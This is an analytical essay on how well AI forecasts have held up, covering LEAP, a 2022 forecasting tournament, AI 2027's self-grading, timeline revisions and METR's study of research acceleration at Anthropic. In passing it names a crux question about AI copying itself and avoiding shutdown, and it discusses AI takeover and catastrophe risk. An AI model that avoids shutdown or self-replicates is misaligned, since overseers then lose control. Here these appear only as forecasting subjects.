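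Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 60% likely. If she says 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.40. Without the squaring, her expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

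In August and September 2025, for example, LEAP panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

AI has since helped solve two more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, largely without human help, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer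 check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The table shows how LEAP's forecasts for 2040 score if these proofs count as a yes, and how they would have scored if the answer had been no.

| Forecast | Position on the panel | Score if yes | Score if no |
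|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Start of the top tenth | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 81% | Start of the top quarter | 0.036 | 0.66 |
| 60% | Median expert | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30% | Top of the bottom quarter | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10% | Top of the bottom tenth | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The median expert did better than someone who guessed 50%, and the bottom quarter did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected the forecasters' explanations, which show whose reasoning held up. Many who gave low probabilities doubted that current kinds of models could do such mathematics at all, and some said it would take "entirely new architectures". One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI published its solution, that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

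Forecasters who gave high odds that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve one within a year or a year and a half. Later press coverage suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. If so, he was right about the problem and off by only about two months, but a rival company solved it. Under the State of AI Report's rules, his prediction would be graded "partial".

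### When a solved problem counts as solved

These scores are provisional because the LEAP question has stricter terms than its wording suggests. Murphy and colleagues count the answer as yes only if, by the deadline, the Clay institute makes a credible report that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, found a solution. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

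The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute said computer verification isn't enough for the prize, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

LEAP's terms mention a report of a solution but not a prize, so a lenient judge might soon accept a statement from the institute. A strict judge would wait for the institute's full process. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) lists the main steps as publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance. Alpöge released code instead of a traditional paper, so the two years may not have started. The process took more than seven years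 for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which the prize has been awarded so far.

The five mathematicians might also disagree about how much the AI contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The panel would have to judge whether he could have finished without it. Navier–Stokes is a clearer case because OpenAI's agents did most of the work.

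The delay could decide the answer for the 2027 deadline, but it probably won't matter for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also helped to write the LEAP study, says he gave only a 2% chance of a yes by the end of 2027. He had worked out from the prize rules that someone would need to publish a solution by the end of 2025. If the question is read strictly, the answer will be no and he will score 0.0004, but a lenient reading could make it yes and give him 0.96, close to the worst possible score.

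Neither score would show whether he understood what AI could do in mathematics. He forecast 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 also cited the two-year rule, so a low probability could reflect either doubt about AI or knowledge of the rule.

### Why one question can't rank forecasters

Even a clear yes on the 2040 question wouldn't identify the best forecasters. When an event happens, whoever gave it the highest probability gets the best score, so someone who says 100% to everything would get a perfect score on that question. Suppose events like this one each have a 60% chance of happening. The best forecast is then 60%, and a forecaster who says 81% is overconfident. Yet she would outscore a forecaster who says 60% on a single question 60% of the time, and she would still be ahead after 20 independent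 questions of the same kind about one time in eight.

AI questions are rarely independent. Forecasts about FrontierMath, the Mathematical Olympiad and the Millennium problems all depend on how good AI becomes at mathematics, so a forecaster who is right about that will probably do well on all three. These three questions provide much less evidence of skill than three unrelated questions would.

Long deadlines also bias the grading. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as yes as soon as it happens, but it can't resolve as no until 2040. Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far therefore counts the early successes and leaves out the eventual failures, which makes optimists look more accurate than they are.

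### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids some of these problems by asking many questions on several subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

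The AI results surprised both groups. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
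|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens, so one row would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. But all four surprises were in the same direction, and superforecasters gave none of the outcomes much more than a 20% chance. The four mistakes may share a cause, since a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been too low on every row.

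Across all subjects, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but the climate questions help explain why the two groups were about equal overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

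Experts' forecasts were clearly closer than superforecasters' on these four AI outcomes, although the two groups were equally accurate overall. Superforecasters' caution about new technology made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which group to consult about AI.

The tournament also compared people's forecasts with those from two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants beat neither method, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

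The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have worked very badly for forecasting AI benchmarks in those years. The result gives more support to forecasters who start with a trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust, and these results gave it no basis for doing so. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions, because 38 outcomes give only a rough measure of skill and few of them concerned AI. But neither people who expect an AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss the idea can cite this tournament as evidence that their side forecasts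 better.

More AI questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### AI 2027's authors grade themselves

The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, while *AI 2027* mostly overestimated it for 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to full automation of coding and then, during 2027, to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

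*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means the measure moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall figure for 2025 is about 0.65.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
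| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario's software-repair forecast was much too high. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written. The scenario predicted a rise to 85%, but the score reached only 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

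This method uses more information than a hit or a miss, but the result still depends on the graders' choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. The authors consider computing power a less direct sign of progress, so they averaged by category rather than counting every prediction equally. Equal counting would have given an average of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Their choice made their own forecasts look worse, which somewhat eases the concern that they graded themselves too generously.

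Time horizons are harder to grade because the chart published with the forecast contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the chart. Both comparisons are fair, since the first tests the model and the second tests the forecast that readers saw.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI research. After the forecast was published, METR released a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project concluded that its starting estimate had been too high. One of its forecasters wrote in a reply to readers that the speedup had grown significantly during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. Both can be true, because a forecast can get the growth about right and still miss the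 level if its starting estimate is wrong.

The authors also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. For example, they had written that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but that the agents would struggle to find widespread use. These judgments are weaker evidence than the numbers. The authors admit that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written principles, was easy to get right because it was already true when they published. They also gave no probabilities for individual events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

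If AI progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events in the scenario's 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the estimated range is mid-2028 to mid-2030. One year is weak evidence for such a projection, and the measures have not moved together since.

In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July, so at least one of them already had $50 billion or more. Time horizons seem to be growing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Its central path had an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but Faisal's report in November estimated that recent models could finish tasks about one working week long.

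### Which way forecasters err

The errors in these records differ by type of question. The next table adds the outcomes of the HAI predictions and the AI Digest survey.

| Type of question | Record | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, forecast by broad panels | 2022 tournament, LEAP | Too low |
| Benchmark scores, forecast by close followers of AI | AI Digest, *AI 2027* | Small or mixed, but too high on software repair |
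| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest, *AI 2027* | Too low |
| Useful products and new physical technology | HAI, the tournament's climate questions | Too early |
| Deals and government action | State of AI Report | Too early |
| Public concern about AI | AI Digest | Too high |

The State of AI Report's own record shows the contrast between research and politics. In the editors' analysis, their predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, with half credit for partials, but only 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Those last two categories had just four predictions each, so turning one miss into a hit would have raised either score to 63%. The pattern still makes sense, because a lab can raise a benchmark score on its own, while a merger or a law needs several parties to act before the deadline.

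This explanation only partly accounts for the predictions about money. The editors often predicted particular deals too early, but they expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off in 2025, and it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. AI revenue has also exceeded most forecasts. Total spending can grow through thousands of separate decisions, so it doesn't depend on any one deal closing on time.

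No single correction would fix all of these errors. Moving every date earlier would have improved the superforecasters' predictions about benchmarks but made most of HAI's product predictions worse. The same errors also may not continue, because most of the AI outcomes come from a few years of fast progress. If progress slowed, the people who now look too cautious about benchmarks could prove the most accurate.

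## Why new evidence does not always bring experts together

Two forecasters can see the same benchmark scores, revenue figures and graded predictions, respond to them correctly, and still disagree more than they did before.

Suppose Maya gives an event a 10% chance and Tom gives it 60%. They then see evidence that is three times likelier if the event is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

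New odds = old odds × 3

Maya's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10% to 25%. Tom's go from 6:4 to 18:4, or from 60% to 82%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 57. More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring them together, provided each piece is independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence | Maya | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
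| None | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| One | 25% | 82% | 57 points |
| Two | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Three | 75% | 98% | 23 points |

The evidence might not have appeared. Suppose it had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Without it, Maya would have dropped to 5% and Tom to 43%, a gap of 38 points. Weighting the two cases by their own forecasts, Maya would have expected a gap of 42 points and Tom a gap of 46. So both should have expected the gap to narrow, even though the evidence they saw widened it.

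In practice, people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If Maya thinks developers tuned their models to the test, she might consider a high score only 1.2 times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, and raise her forecast to 12%. If Tom considers it five times as likely, he raises his forecast to 88%, and the gap between them grows to 76 points.

### LEAP's repeated question

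LEAP asked its panelists in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, to forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each panelist divided their probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

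The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

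One level is a large change on this scale, so the 74% includes people who changed their minds considerably. Someone who moved from 7.5 to 8.4 would count as unchanged. More surprisingly, one participant in nine became much less impressed with AI during nine months of fast progress. Some may have had good reasons, but some of the movement is probably noise, since few people would divide their probability in exactly the same way twice.

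The two expert groups moved closer together. The difference between their means fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17, mostly because superforecasters raised their forecasts more. The experts also moved slightly further from the public.

These figures don't show whether individual experts moved closer to one another. The share who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, which suggests some clustering. But two experts can share a top choice and still disagree about the other levels, with one putting most of her remaining probability on level 7 and the other on level 10. The rise in the average also doesn't show whether the spread narrowed or widened. It would have narrowed if the people who raised their forecasts had started low, and widened if they had started high.

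### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in more detail than any other group, so readers can see which evidence changed each author's forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland both worked on *AI 2027*. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025 their medians were 2030 and 2035, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article they wrote with several others, including critics of their scenario. Both forecasts had moved later, and the gap between them had grown from three years to five.

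In 2026 they moved the other way. For most of the year, their main forecast was for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
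| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Coding speedup, revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their forecast dates forward, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months. After seeing the same new results, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months. Both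 forecasts moved by about the same amount overall, so they remained roughly two years apart.

By August the authors had less confidence in time horizons and had added forecasts based on revenue and uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

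Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between conflicting measurements. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its method understated the true figure, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation would have given September 2027 using the staff average and May 2029 using the top of METR's range. Readers who accept the rest of the method could therefore reach dates 20 months apart if they trust different measurements.

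Kokotajlo said he was somewhat more confident because the three methods gave him nearly the same answer. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. His colleagues were more cautious about the model. Lifland pushed his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and used 60%.

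Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters' views converged, but this may be weak evidence about experts in general, because these forecasters share a model, discuss their forecasts and publish together. Gaps measured in years also tend to shrink as the forecast dates get closer. Two people who expect something in 2030 and 2035 are about five years apart, while two who both expect it within 14 months can be at most 14 months apart.

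### One report, several conclusions

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

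METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate came from AI, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Before the report, the chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

When something that unlikely seems to have happened, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mainly concluded that their model was wrong. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

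Cotra interpreted the findings much as Lifland and colleagues did, though she did not work on her METR colleagues' study or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

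The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under" (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He thought many people were belatedly reacting to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. This suggests another reason why one report can change people's views by different amounts. When METR confirmed the companies' claims, people who had dismissed them as marketing had much more to revise than people who had already believed them.

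Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed the findings at first, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI probably caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In one model he cites, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

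Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speedups of up to 12 times. He calculates that even if the true speedup were seven times, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he translates into a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This is a useful check, but the estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with its older GPT-5.2 model rather than with no AI, and so left out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

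Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's report is evidence only about whether AI is speeding up AI research at one company. METR didn't study whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything else, which many people with long timelines doubt. They expect AI to need data from other fields that no amount of AI research can supply.

This difference can move people's forecasts further apart even if they agree completely about METR's findings. Suppose two readers both raise their probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 60%. One thinks such a system would have an 80% chance of leading to expert-level AI in every field by the end of the year, and the other thinks 10%. The first reader's forecast for expert-level AI rises from 16% to 48%, and the second's rises from 2% to 6%, so the gap between them grows from 14 percentage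 points to 42.

### Why LEAP's dates are so much later

The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a narrower milestone, so its forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work is a better comparison. The project requires such a system to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. Yet Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039.

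Other differences explain part of the gap. LEAP's cost limit and panel vote could make its forecast dates years later, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Most importantly, LEAP's members answered six months before METR published its findings, and some would probably give earlier dates now.

Even so, the two sides were far apart in the spring. Between the previous November and April, Lifland's median moved forward by about a year and a half, from 2035 to roughly 2033. That was some 17 years before the LEAP expert's date, although both could see the same public evidence.

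### An eight-week attempt to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether discussion can close such gaps. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants discussed the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. They weren't trying to agree on what AI would do in the next year.

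For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were skeptical. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

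The skeptics and the concerned participants barely moved toward each other. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but the debate doesn't explain all of that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

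The starting gap was very large. By Bayes' rule, to move from 0.10% to 25%, a skeptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few events that could happen within a few years would provide evidence that strong.

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of the questions would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term questions therefore explained little of the dispute. Many measures of AI ability and near-term economic effects,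 which take up much of the annual prediction exercises, were not strong cruxes.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem. They also agreed about some of the largest questions. Skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, using a broader definition that included large falls in population or well-being.

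Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to general assumptions about how the world works. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and they started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. These assumptions affect what each group counts as strong evidence, so a new theoretical argument for danger might sway concerned participants while skeptics wait for a demonstration.

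The project had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them for their strong disagreement, so it can't show how a typical group of experts would respond. It also took place before most of the recent progress in AI. But lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result, because each skeptic spent about 80 hours on the project, far more than people spend on most disputes about AI.

### Opposing views with similar short-term forecasts

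People with opposite views of AI's long-term future may not disagree much about the next few years. In July 2025, researchers from both sides spent two days at a workshop hosted by the think tank CSET, looking for strong near-term disagreements, and found none. The Asterisk article came out of that discussion. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen wrote it with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

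Both sides agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail in 2029 at simple errands such as booking a flight to Paris. They thought AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also expected "strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, to arrive no earlier than 2029, though *AI 2027* only barely agreed.

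The two sides expected similar test scores, so those scores can't do much to show which is right. Like Lifland and Erdil, they differ on how closely benchmarks track real work. Observations are most useful where the two sides predict different results.

| Observation | *AI 2027* authors | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Progress accelerates dramatically | A shortage of real-world data and other obstacles limit the acceleration |
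| AI handles everyday errands reliably | Plausibly by 2030, probably by 2035 | Probably much later |
| Strong AGI | More likely than not by 2035 | Not soon, and only through long use in the real world |
| Jobs in which people outperform the best AI | Few or none after strong AGI | Many for at least 50 years |

Kapoor and Narayanan said their view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They also said they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. According to a commenter quoted in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

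The two sides already agree on less than they did. Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with expecting strong AGI no earlier than 2029. Both sides had also thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem largely without human help in September 2026. Since both sides were wrong about this, the result doesn't favor either.

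METR's findings come closer to a real test. Both sides had expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because the parts that AI couldn't do would hold back the rest. An overall pace of 1.9 times the old rate is just short of Anthropic's definition of dramatic. *AI 2027* took it as a sign that full automation is near. But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument allows for a one-off speedup that ends at the next obstacle, and a single year of faster progress could fit either account.
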